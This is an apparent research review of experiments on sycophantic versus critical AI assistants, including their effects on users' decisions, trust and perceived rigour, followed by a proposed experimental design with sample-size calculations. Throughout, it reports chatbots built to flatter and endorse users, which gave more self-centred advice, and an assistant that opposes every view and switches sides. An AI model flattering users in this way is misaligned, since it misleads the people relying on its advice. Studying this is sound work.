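The strength of the chatbots' instructions also matters in some cases. In the political experiments, chatbots told to validate people had effects that standard models did not. In trial runs of the programming study, students often asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, and the two chatbots then behaved much alike. To bring out the difference, the researchers encouraged students to state their own theories first. But strong instructions can't explain the results on personal conflicts, because the sycophantic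 chatbot used there endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The unusual chatbot was the one it was compared with, which disapproved of what people had done.

Naveed and Fain found much less when they compared an ordinary model with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones. Among 200 people who discussed policies such as a four-day working week, the version they used didn't detectably affect how often they changed their opinions, although the objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to leave them less confident. Among 198 people who wrote emails, the version didn't detectably affect the quality of the final draft. With only about 50 people per version, the experiments could have missed moderate effects. Neither experiment included a group without AI.

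Differences in the outcomes measured probably explain much of the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants faced unfamiliar problems, where a fact or a calculation could easily change their minds. People have usually already thought about their politics and their quarrels, and have more pride at stake in them. The findings are also more alike when the studies measure similar things. The more sycophantic chatbot in the economic tasks made people surer of their initial leanings, much as the validating chatbots did in the political experiments, but it didn't make their choices more extreme.

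The restaurant decision involves both kinds of problem. An agreeable assistant might well point out the liability clause, but it may be less likely to ask how the friend would take a refusal, or whether the investor would consider the deal if a stranger had offered it. In the experiments on personal conflicts, the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often than the disapproving ones did.

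## Why criticism can seem rigorous, and when users dislike it

Someone deciding whether to invest in a friend's restaurant can seldom check an AI assistant's assessment before acting on it, so they judge it partly by how it sounds. A critical assessment may sound more expert than a favourable one, but it may also annoy them. Either reaction can affect how they respond to the criticism, whether or not it is right.

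### Clever, unpleasant reviewers

In 1983 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published the paper "Brilliant but Cruel". According to her account in The Dish's *(How does one describe being good at sucking at something?)* (2014), she gave 55 students excerpts from two New York Times book reviews by the same person. She had removed the reviewer's name and reworded each review to make a positive and a negative version. The students thought the negative reviewer was much more intelligent, and most thought that reviewer was more competent. They also found the negative reviewer colder and crueller.

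The students might have been reasoning sensibly. Finding real faults in a book can take more knowledge than praising it, so harsh reviewers could be cleverer on average. But that would hardly explain another of Amabile's results. Negative reviewers seemed more intelligent, competent and expert even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful, according to her abstract, which Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent* quotes.

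People may criticise partly to get this credit. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes a companion study in which people gave harsher ratings when they believed their audience had higher status than they did. An assistant has no reputation to protect, but it could pick up the same habit if harshness impresses the people who score its replies during training.

One paper with student readers is limited evidence, and Amabile's abstract mentions earlier research with apparently contradictory results. Later work on first impressions is consistent with hers. Kervyn (2015) found that people judged a competent, cold person to be more competent than a competent, warm one, and Yzerbyt found a similar pattern in judgements of groups. These experiments don't replicate Amabile's, because participants formed impressions from descriptions, not criticism. But they raise the possibility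 that coldness helps most when there is already some sign of competence, which an assistant's fluent prose usually provides.

Amabile's rewording changed the verdict on the book and, judging by the ratings of cruelty, the tone as well. Her experiment therefore can't show whether the negative verdict or the cold tone impressed readers. Her students were also reading about someone else's book rather than their own work.

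### Harsh marks from an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people accept harsh judgements more readily when they think an AI made them. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. The 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers out of five, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The teachers had a checklist of which answers were correct. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a human colleague or an AI.

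The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark, on average.

| The mark of 5 was | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the mark came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that students lost an extra 0.30 points out of ten under the AI label (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22% of the gap when teachers thought the mark came from a colleague. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%.

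When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the confidence interval was very wide (−0.63 to 0.41), so the effect could still be as large as the one for harsh marks. The better evidence that harshness matters comes from an analysis of all the teachers together, in which the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

The table also shows that, under either label, teachers corrected harsh marks more fully than lenient ones, perhaps because few teachers like cutting a student's mark from 5 to 2. This doesn't fit the idea that harsh judgements simply seem more accurate. The experiment shows that teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they were labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's, but not that teachers believed harsh marks in general.

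Goulas and colleagues, citing Amabile, suggest that the teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But the teachers gave those ratings after choosing their own marks, so a teacher who had left the 5 almost unchanged may have rated the grader highly to justify that choice. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation, since it depends on the AI label raising the grader's perceived ability.

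The checklist made the right answer easy to work out, but teachers still corrected only about half of the three-point error. This suggests that users may miss an assistant's mistakes even when they have the means to check. However, the mark came without reasons, so the experiment can't show how people respond to an argument.

The biggest difference from ordinary pushback is that the teachers were judging students' work, not their own. The would-be investor is in much the same position as the teachers when she asks an assistant to assess her friend's business plan. If she wrote the plan herself, she is closer to the student, who has more reason to contest a harsh mark.

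### What people choose when the problem is their own

People who brought their own problems to a chatbot mostly preferred one that took their side. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person then had a short conversation with each of three chatbots. One affirmed the person's views, one stayed neutral, and one questioned them and offered counterarguments. The researchers gave all three chatbots the same instructions about tone, labelled them only as Models A, B and C, and varied their order.

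When asked which of the three chatbots they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither of the others attracted more than about a quarter. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the rest to say that it had understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging chatbot to say that the sycophantic one was the easiest to talk to.

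People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. The two groups didn't differ detectably in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. These answers don't establish that opposition makes a chatbot look objective without making it more useful. Nobody assessed whether the advice was good, and each person was explaining a choice they had just made. People who value objectivity may have been drawn to the challenging chatbot in the first place, and many who chose the sycophantic one may also have thought the challenging one more objective but not wanted to talk to it.

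A longer experiment in the same paper gives a better idea of the harm this preference might do. Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 people, some of whom discussed personal decisions with one of the three chatbots for three weeks, while others used no AI. The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who used the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used either of the other two. They also said they were more likely to act on the advice, which was more self-centred and less considerate of other people than the other chatbots' advice.

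Good criticism will help less if users are less likely to act on advice from an assistant that challenges them. However, these were people's stated intentions, and the topics had no known right answers. About 16% of the people with a chatbot didn't complete all 12 sessions, with no detectable difference between the challenging version and the other two. But they earned a bonus for finishing, and people who find an assistant irritating at home have no such incentive to keep using it.

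### Praise for the reasoning, but less trust

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) appears to give a clearer example of opposition seeming rigorous. In the study, 83 students discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth can help protect the environment. One chatbot disagreed with everything the student said, one agreed with everything, and a third gave an argument on each side. Students who talked to the opposing chatbot tended to praise its logic and reasoning, while those who talked to the others more often called theirs friendly and knowledgeable.

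Of the 27 students who talked to the opposing chatbot, 14 said it had been useful in preparing for a later discussion, and only 8 of those mentioned its reasoning. The researchers also didn't hold the arguments constant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote them during the conversation, so students with the opposing chatbot heard different arguments from the others, and probably more that were new to them. The 8 students may have praised the reasoning because it was better, because it was new to them, or because it came from an opponent.

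After talking to the chatbot, each student discussed the same question with a person who secretly worked for the researchers and used a fixed list of arguments, so this part of the experiment had more control over the arguments. Among students who liked this person, 13 of those who had talked to the opposing chatbot (68%) mentioned the quality of the person's reasoning, while those who had talked to the other chatbots mostly mentioned the person's friendliness. The numbers are again small, but they suggest that an argumentative chatbot may make people pay more attention to reasoning, whoever is doing it. If so, some of the praise for the opposing chatbot may have come from this added attention rather than from how well it argued.

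In contrast, students trusted the opposing chatbot least, rating it 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.17 for the agreeing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. These ratings don't suggest that opposition seemed rigorous, because they covered whether the advice seemed credible and objective, and a chatbot that looked more rigorous should have scored higher. Yet 59% of students in the opposing group changed their stated position, compared with 31% in the balanced group and 33% in the agreeing group, though the difference from the agreeing group was not significant. A user can apparently change her mind after talking to an assistant she doesn't much trust, as many people did with the unreliable advisers in Jones's experiments.

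Some of the distrust may have been justified. The opposing chatbot had to disagree with whatever the student currently believed, so if a student adopted its view, it had to switch sides. Two students complained that it changed its opinion. One called it unreliable because, the student said, it had adopted the student's view after a single question. Three others found it pushy or rigid. Informed pushback shouldn't involve such switches, because the assistant could agree once the user reached the conclusion it thought right.

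### An accurate assistant that people rated lower

Naveed and Fain told their "objective" assistant to be direct and respectful, but people found it less respectful than the ordinary version of the same model. In the policy discussions, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, on five-point scales. All three differences are too large to attribute to chance. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one on any of these ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people liked a more sycophantic chatbot no better than an ordinary one. Developers may therefore gain little approval by adding flattery to an already agreeable assistant, even if they lose some by removing it.

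The objective version was much better at keeping to correct answers when a simulated user argued with it, but participants weren't rating those answers. Their low ratings came from discussions of policies that have no right answer, and nobody measured whether the objective version's arguments were sounder than the ordinary version's. The ratings therefore may not mean that people were punishing accuracy.

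The other reason is that the objective version was no more accurate when users didn't argue. It answered 53.0% of 12,032 general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 54.3% for the ordinary version. Its advantage was in resisting pressure, so users would lose much accuracy by choosing the more pleasant version only if they argued with its answers.

It's also unclear what people disliked. The objective version's instructions were to push back directly on mistakes, but also to skip unnecessary praise, avoid filler and stop once it had made its point. People may have minded the disagreement, the missing praise or the brevity. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they didn't vary agreement and tone separately. This matters to developers because, if people disliked the tone, warmer wording could fix the problem without making the assistant less willing to disagree. Developers would have to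 choose between honesty and users' approval only if people disliked the disagreement itself.

People also lost confidence in their opinions more often with the objective version (13.9% of discussions) than with the ordinary one (3.6%). The odds of a loss were about five times as high, but with so few losses, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14. The pattern across the other versions isn't consistent, since people lost confidence in 9.7% of discussions with the most sycophantic version, which was instructed never to say that they were wrong. On questions without a right answer, we can't tell whether any of these people were overconfident beforehand.

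### Why no difference in quality doesn't mean equal quality

In Naveed and Fain's email study, the final drafts were of similar quality whichever version had given the feedback, but the experiment was too small to show that the objective version's criticism annoyed people without improving their drafts.

Feedback from the ordinary version raised the average email's score by about 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 5. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft, final emails scored 0.03 points higher with the objective version than with the ordinary one (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). Relative to that 0.29-point improvement, the data are consistent with the objective version's feedback improving emails over 60% more than the ordinary version's or over 40% less, so the result can't establish that the two kinds of feedback were equally good.

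To show that two assistants are about equally good, researchers have to choose the largest difference that would not matter, then get a confidence interval that lies entirely within that limit. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. To rule out any difference larger than 0.05 points, Naveed and Fain would have needed at least nine times as many people, or roughly 450 for each version instead of 50.

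The task may also have left little for good criticism to improve. People were working on emails complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and 64% of them described their written English as advanced. Those using the objective version lengthened their emails by about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary version, though that difference may be due to chance. An objection to a business plan could matter far more than advice on the wording of a complaint.

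### Counterarguments and tested understanding

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared people's confidence in their understanding with their performance on a test. The 85 participants, mostly students, each used one of four chatbots. The standard chatbot answered questions in full. A second asked people to explain its answers back in their own words, a third presented counterarguments and common misconceptions, and a fourth gave hints instead of solutions. Participants used their chatbot to learn about an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins. They rated how well they understood each one and answered a test question, which a researcher marked.

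People who used the standard chatbot were the most overconfident. They rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3 on the test. Those who had to explain the answers back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36. After correction for multiple comparisons, the higher score could be due to chance, but the direction makes sense, since people who try to explain something are likely to notice what they don't understand.

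The results for counterarguments are less clear. On the puzzle, people with the counterargument chatbot scored about a point higher out of 4 than people with the standard one, who averaged 1.40. The difference was substantial but not significant after correction (p = .08), and it was smaller on the concept. Only the chatbot that gave hints clearly beat the standard one, and only on the puzzle. The hints helped people work towards an answer without opposing their beliefs.

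Counterarguments didn't seem to bother people in this experiment. Trust was about the same for all four chatbots, and people with the counterargument version reported the highest mental demand but the lowest frustration. Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that hard thinking needn't be unpleasant if it feels purposeful. However, the differences in overall workload between versions could easily be due to chance. People could also skip the counterargument exercises, and they answered only 0.8 of the roughly 2.5 quizzes offered per task. Being able to ignore most of the chatbot's objections may have made them easier to tolerate.

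The chatbots also differed in more than their counterarguments. All three alternatives gave shorter answers than the standard chatbot and, unlike it, offered summaries and quizzes. Some of the higher test scores may have come from those features.

### Two separate mistakes

People who mistake harshness for accuracy are too willing to accept bad criticism, which leads to harmful reversals. A separate mistake is to underrate accurate criticism because it is unpleasant, which prevents corrective revisions. One person can make both mistakes, even about the same assistant. Amabile's students thought the harsh reviewer was clever and unkind, and a user who felt that way about an assistant might let it talk her out of a sound plan and later stop consulting it.

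The evidence for the first mistake comes mainly from onlookers, like the readers of book reviews and the teachers who marked other people's work, and is much weaker for people whose own views are being criticized. Some of those who chose a challenging chatbot called it objective, but the students who argued about economic growth found an opposing chatbot less credible than a balanced one. People may be more impressed by harsh criticism when it's aimed at somebody else.

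For the second mistake, there is good evidence that people tend to like critical assistants less, much as rude AI teammates lowered psychological safety in groups. It's harder to show that people undervalue correct criticism. The closest evidence is from the trials of politically slanted assistants, which people trusted less than neutral ones even though they did better with the slanted ones. Naveed and Fain's ratings can't settle the question, because nobody knows whether the criticism people disliked was correct.

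Disliking criticism can protect people. If the would-be investor is considering a sound plan and the assistant opposes every plan, her irritation may keep her from giving up the plan. The same irritation would hurt her if the assistant had spotted the liability clause. She needs to respond differently to the two objections, and admiring a critic's toughness or being annoyed by its rudeness doesn't help her do that.

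Developers who use ratings to train an assistant have a similar problem. Asking people how satisfied they are would tend to reward flattery, while asking how expert or objective the assistant seemed might reward harshness. Combining the two questions wouldn't necessarily reward accuracy, and might produce the assistant Goedecke describes, which flatters clever people by raising easy objections.

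## An experiment that could settle how much an assistant should disagree

If users' ratings can't show whether an assistant's criticism is accurate, researchers have to score the users' decisions directly. Several experiments have done this, but each left out a comparison that a developer would need. Most had no group that decided without AI, and in nearly all, the assistant that disagreed also gave people different facts. A better experiment would keep the facts the same and change only whether, when and how the assistant disagrees.

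### Choosing the decisions

Each participant would make ten decisions that have a right answer. In one, they might read a page about a real restaurant and predict whether it was still open two years later. For each decision, they would choose an answer and say how likely it was to be right, from 50% to 100%. Researchers would record both before introducing the AI, so they could count separately how often participants changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

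The choice of questions could easily decide the outcome, because an assistant that disagrees does well when most people start out wrong. Researchers should therefore draw questions at random from a large existing collection. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), an experiment on fact-checking, did this with a database of about 42,000 statements. A separate group should answer the questions first, to show how hard each one is.

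Some of the questions should be forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, since a model's training data may include old cases. For others, participants should have information the assistant lacks, perhaps from a video of the restaurant on a Friday night. People who consult an assistant about their own lives usually have such information, and an experiment without it would overstate how useful the assistant's opinion is.

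The experiment should also give participants a reason to be accurate. Agarwal and colleagues paid 35 cents for each correct answer and ran a $20 lottery in which participants who reported more accurate probabilities had a better chance of winning. Under this scheme, people earn the most, on average, by reporting what they believe.

### Five conditions that share the same facts

Researchers would prepare four further facts about each restaurant, each with a sentence saying whether it makes closure more or less likely. A one-year lease, for example, makes closure more likely. People who don't know whether the restaurant survived would choose the facts, and others would check them against the sources. Every assistant would then present all four facts. The table shows what happens after a participant predicts that the restaurant survived.

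| Condition | What happens next |
|---|---|
| No AI | The participant rereads the page and answers again |
| Facts only | The assistant presents the four facts and gives no opinion |
| Agreement | The assistant presents the same facts and says it thinks the restaurant survived |
| Unconditional pushback | The assistant presents the same facts and says it thinks the restaurant closed |
| Informed pushback | The assistant presents the same facts and gives the verdict it reached before seeing the participant's answer |

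The no-AI group answers twice because some people change their minds without any help. It should also spend at least as long on its second answer as the other groups do, so that extra thinking time can't explain those groups' results.

All the assistants should run on the same model. Participants could reply twice, and the assistant would have to answer using only the prepared material. Researchers would check the transcripts for anything outside it. Without this rule, the opposing assistant might help by adding a useful fact or do harm by inventing one. But the rule also makes unconditional pushback safer than in ordinary use, where a model that has to defend a false answer usually makes false statements.

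Holding the facts constant also excludes one way a real assistant can disagree, which is by choosing what to mention. The choice of examples mattered a great deal in the number game, so a follow-up experiment should let the agreeing and opposing assistants each pick two of the four facts.

Half of the participants in each AI condition would get a warm assistant and half a cold one. The warm version might thank people for working through the case, while the cold one would go straight to the facts. Neither should comment on the person's reasoning, because praise is a form of agreement. The warm and cold messages should also be equally long, so that nobody mistakes an effect of length for an effect of tone.

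Participants shouldn't learn what instructions their assistant has, since ordinary users don't know either. Hiding the instructions also allows a useful comparison between the informed and unconditional assistants, which send the same message whenever the model's own verdict differs from the participant's. If people respond to that message the same way on the first question but differently by the tenth, they have probably noticed that the unconditional one always objects.

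### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Facts only and no AI | Information |
| Unconditional pushback and facts only | Opposition |
| Agreement and facts only | Agreement |
| Informed pushback and facts only | The assistant's own verdict |
| Informed and unconditional pushback | Choosing when to object |
| Warm and cold assistants | Tone |

Researchers could compare the agreeing and opposing assistants each with the facts-only condition to tell whether a gap between the two came from the agreement, the opposition or both.

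In the informed condition, the model's verdict is itself information. If a model is right 80% of the time, its disagreement is a reason for doubt even without an argument. Better results with informed pushback might therefore come from knowing the model's answer rather than from having to defend one's own.

### Two existing experiments to build on

*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) tested conditions similar to some of these. In the study, 402 people predicted whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group had no AI, and another saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation. A third saw evidence for and against each price but no recommendation, much like the facts-only condition.

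The fourth group used a system that critiqued their reasons. If someone predicted a high price because of the living area and the condition of the house, the system might ask how considering the number of bedrooms as well would change their confidence. It then gave its own estimate of the change and a corresponding figure from past sales, but never its own prediction of the price. It filled in the details in fixed sentences, so that differences in writing style couldn't affect the results. The warm and cold assistants could use the same method.

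When the AI's prediction was wrong, people using this system gave the same wrong answer 54% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw recommendations. But when the AI was right, they gave a different answer 28% of the time, compared with 20% for the recommendation group. The AI was right for about 80% of the houses, so for every 100 houses, people using the system gave a different answer from the AI's on about 6 more houses where it was right and only 2 or 3 more where it was wrong.

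The overall accuracy of people using the critiquing system didn't differ significantly from any other group's. The group that saw recommendations and the group that saw evidence were both more accurate than the group without AI. People using the critiquing system also reported more effort than any other group, and 75 of the 102 who gave a valid answer would have preferred a plain recommendation. Some said the system gave them too much information or made them doubt themselves. Critiquing people's reasons would be worth adding as a sixth condition, but it takes too much extra work to stand in for informed pushback.

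Agarwal and colleagues tested whether an AI should assist people at all. In their main experiment, about 2,000 people each judged whether 40 statements were true. In some conditions they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true, and in others the AI decided the cases it was confident about.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
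| The AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people alone otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people who saw its probability otherwise | 74.9% |

People did better when they saw the AI's probability, but still slightly worse than if they had copied it, mainly because they were too sure of their own information. When the AI was unsure about a statement, seeing its probability made almost no difference. An assistant that gives informed pushback should therefore object only when it is fairly confident. Researchers could set the confidence threshold in a pilot study, after checking how often the model is right at each level of confidence.

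In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best arrangement would still leave some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Fact-checking suits an AI unusually well, since people seldom have private knowledge about the statements. Even so, the results of the proposed experiment should include the model's accuracy on its own, because pushback that improves people's answers may still leave them less accurate than the assistant's.

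### A benchmark without conversation

People and an AI can also combine their judgements without talking. Researchers would average each participant's initial probability with the probability the model gave on its own. This needs no extra participants, because the experiment records both numbers anyway.

Averaging has a mathematical advantage under the Brier score. If a person's forecast is a and the model's is b, then:

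score of the average = average of the two scores − (a − b)²/4

Suppose a person gives a restaurant a 70% chance of survival and the model gives it 40%, for an average of 55%. If the restaurant closes, the squared errors of the two forecasts are 0.49 and 0.16, which average 0.325, while the 55% forecast has an error of 0.3025. If it survives, the two errors average 0.225, and the 55% forecast has an error of 0.2025. The averaged forecast's error is lower by 0.0225 in both cases. Averaging always beats choosing one of the two forecasts at random, though it can do worse than the better forecaster alone.

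*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that keeping judgements separate can work, although the researchers didn't test a simple average. In their method, a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In simulations using more than 41,000 human judgements from 10 datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide (95% credible interval 3.73 to 5.27).

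The second person partly explains this result but also adds work, since the method needed one in 22% to 49% of cases. The method did worse than AI advice with explanations in a few comparisons on detecting fake hotel reviews, which people could hardly tell from real ones. Combining separate answers also works best when people and the AI make different mistakes, and success appeared to depend on this in a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026).

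If the average of the separate judgements is as accurate as the users of the best assistant, the conversation adds nothing to accuracy. People might still want it to help them understand the decision, but a developer could no longer justify pushback by saying it makes users more accurate.

### What to measure

The main outcomes should be the share of final answers that are right and the average Brier score, both calculated over all decisions. Sorting decisions by whether the initial judgement was right helps explain a result, but it can make an empty objection look helpful. For the same reason, researchers should subtract the no-AI group's rates of corrective revision and harmful reversal from those of the other groups.

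Berger and colleagues use a method called signal detection that separates two reasons why people accept an objection. One is that they can tell good objections from bad ones, and the other is that they tend to give way. Let H be the share of correct objections that people accept, and F the share of mistaken ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. Then:

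discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people accepted 34% of the AI's correct disagreements and 20% of its mistaken ones, which gives a discrimination of about 0.43 and a reluctance of 0.63. In Jones's experiments, where models argued with people, the shares were 81% and 71%, which gives a discrimination of 0.32 and a reluctance of −0.72. The tasks differed, but people seem to have been about equally bad at recognising a good objection in both. They gave way much more readily in Jones's experiments.

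This measure would test the main argument for unconditional pushback. If opposition makes people think harder, their discrimination should be higher than in the facts-only condition. If it only makes them give way, their reluctance will fall and their discrimination will stay the same.

Researchers should also measure calibration, how long people take, and whether they look anything up. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in about 10% less effort when they saw the AI's probability. An assistant that improves accuracy by one point but doubles the time may not be worth using for small decisions.

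The experiment needs separate questions about perceived rigour, which participants would answer after each conversation but before finding out whether they were right. They would also say whether they wanted to use the assistant again. To give this answer consequences, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* used a choice that could affect which chatbot people got later.

### Whether perceived rigour predicts accuracy

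Researchers should test this link between ratings and accuracy separately within each condition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people rate the opposing assistant 6 out of 7 on average and are right 65% of the time, while people rate the agreeing assistant 4 and are right 60% of the time. If the researchers pool the two groups, higher ratings will go with higher accuracy, even if ratings are no help in telling which of the opposing assistant's conversations were good.

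People also differ in how generously they rate things, so the analysis should compare each person's ratings with their own average:

log-odds of a right final answer = a + b × (rating − the person's average rating) + controls

The controls are question difficulty and whether the initial judgement was right. A positive b means that people tend to be right more often after conversations they rate as more rigorous. If b is near zero, the ratings don't predict accuracy in that condition. A negative b would be the most worrying result, because people would tend to be wrong more often after conversations they rate as more rigorous.

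A further analysis should look at participants whose first answer was right but who then met an objection from the assistant. If those who switched rated the assistant as more rigorous than the others did, they may have given up a right answer because of its manner. But they might also have raised their ratings afterwards to justify switching, a problem that affected the experiment on teachers' marks. Half of the participants should therefore rate the assistant before giving their final answer. The other half should rate it afterwards, in case being asked early makes people more suspicious.

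### How many people it would take

To compare the shares of right answers in two conditions, p₁ and p₂, each condition needs about this many independent decisions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 60% to 65%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4675/0.0025, or about 1,470 decisions in each condition.

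Ten decisions by one person contain less information than ten decisions by different people, because some people are right more often than others. If the correlation between one person's results is .1, researchers need 1 + 9 × .1 = 1.9 times as many decisions as they would if each came from a different person, or about 2,790 decisions from 280 people making ten each.

A five-point rise is probably too much to expect. In Agarwal's experiment, seeing the AI's probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 points compared with having no AI, and the difference between two ways of presenting the same facts may well be smaller. Researchers would need about 1,130 people in each condition to detect a rise of 2.5 points, and about 1,250 in each to show that two conditions are equal to within 2.5 points.

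A reasonable plan is therefore 1,250 people in each of the five conditions, or 6,250 in all. This could detect a difference as small as about 2.4 points between two conditions. The smallest detectable difference rises to about 2.8 points if the researchers use a stricter significance level to account for three main comparisons (facts only against no AI, and each kind of pushback against facts only). To test tone, they could compare all 2,500 people who have warm assistants with all 2,500 who have cold ones, which could detect a difference as small as about 1.7 points.

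These calculations assume a large number of questions. If everyone answered the same ten, the results might apply only to those ten, however many people took part. Several hundred questions would be safer, and the analysis should account for similarity among answers to the same question, as Agarwal's did.

### Why interactions need far more people

An interaction is a difference between two effects. If opposition raises accuracy by 6.25 points when the assistant is warm and by 3.75 when it is cold, its average effect is 5 points and the interaction is 2.5 points.

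The interaction is harder to detect than the average effect for two reasons. Its standard error is twice as large, because researchers estimate it from four groups, each half the size of the two they compare for the average effect. The interaction in this example is also half as large as the average effect. Researchers must therefore cut its standard error to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many people. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Detecting the average effect of 5 points takes 560 people, so detecting the interaction would take nearly 9,000.

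An experiment needs fewer people to detect a larger interaction. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, if a second factor reduces an effect by 70%, researchers need four times as many people in each group as they needed to find the original effect. If a cold tone reduced the effect of opposition this much, the experiment would need about 4,500 people in four groups. Data Colada also warns against the common shortcut of concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't, as might happen if opposition had a significant effect only with the warm assistant.

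The proposed experiment could detect an interaction between tone and opposition only if it was about 5 points or more. It should therefore treat tone and stance as separate questions and leave smaller interactions to later work. Sommet, Weissman and colleagues (2022) estimate in *How many participants do I need to test an interaction?* that a mixed design, in which one of the factors varies within each person, raises power by 75% without adding participants. Question difficulty is such a factor, because everyone would get both easy and hard questions. The experiment could therefore more easily show whether opposition works only on hard questions than whether it works only in a warm tone.

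### A trial lasting six months

People may respond differently to an assistant's hundredth objection than to its first, so a second trial would last six months. Researchers would give each person one of four assistants to use for their own questions: an ordinary one, one that gives facts without taking sides, one that gives informed pushback, or one that opposes everything. A fifth group would get no assistant. The assistant that opposes everything should drop its instruction to disagree when someone asks about health, safety or the law, because it might otherwise argue against seeing a doctor.

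Everyone would also make four scored forecasts a week, with or without their assistant. Researchers should pay people for completing the forecasts but not for using the assistant, because paying for use would hide how many people would otherwise stop. They should count someone as having quit after, say, four weeks without a conversation, and ask those who quit which other assistants they use instead.

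The main analysis must include the people who stop using the assistant. Suppose people get 60% of forecasts right without an assistant. With the critical assistant, those who keep using it get 66% right, and those who give it up get 60%. If 40% give it up, the whole group averages 63.6%. Analyzing only the people who stayed would show a gain of 6 points, although giving people the assistant produced a gain of only 3.6. The result could be even more misleading if the people who stayed were better forecasters to begin with.

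To find out whether people learn to ignore constant objections, researchers would include the same kind of test case in the first week and every two months after that. In each case, all four assistants would raise a prepared objection, which would be correct half the time. If people start to accept fewer of both the correct and the mistaken objections, they are learning to ignore the assistant. If they reject more of the mistaken ones but still accept the correct ones, they have learned to judge its criticism. The first pattern seems more likely with unconditional pushback, since that assistant objects whether or not the user is right.

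The trial should also show whether using the assistant improves people's reasoning without it. Participants would answer new questions without AI at the start, at the end and a month after losing the assistant. Before giving each answer, they would list the strongest reason against it, which would show whether they had picked up the habit of criticising their own ideas. Tian and colleagues tested people before and after they used their system and found no significant learning, but most people finished the study in less than half an hour, and each test covered only five houses. The group without an assistant is important here too, because everyone may improve with practice, and people who rely on an assistant could improve less.

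With about 100 forecasts from each person, the trial would need about 650 people in each group to detect a difference of 2.5 points. More forecasts per person would barely reduce this number, because some people are better forecasters than others. Groups of that size could also detect a rise from 20% to about 27% in the share of people who quit.

### What conversation logs can and cannot show

Developers already have records of how people react to disagreement in ordinary use. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's software used a model to label each conversation and showed the researchers only totals for groups of similar conversations.

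They found friction in 49.7% of conversations and say it was often productive, which they note fits research on human teams, where disagreement about complex work can help. But they define friction as anything that slows the user's progress, including vague requests and wrong answers from the model. Like the broader survey questions about team conflict, this definition groups disagreement with things simply going badly. Challenging the model's reasoning was among the most productive responses to friction and led to a productive outcome in 81.5% of cases. In those cases the user disagreed with the assistant, whereas the proposed experiment would test an assistant that disagrees with the user.

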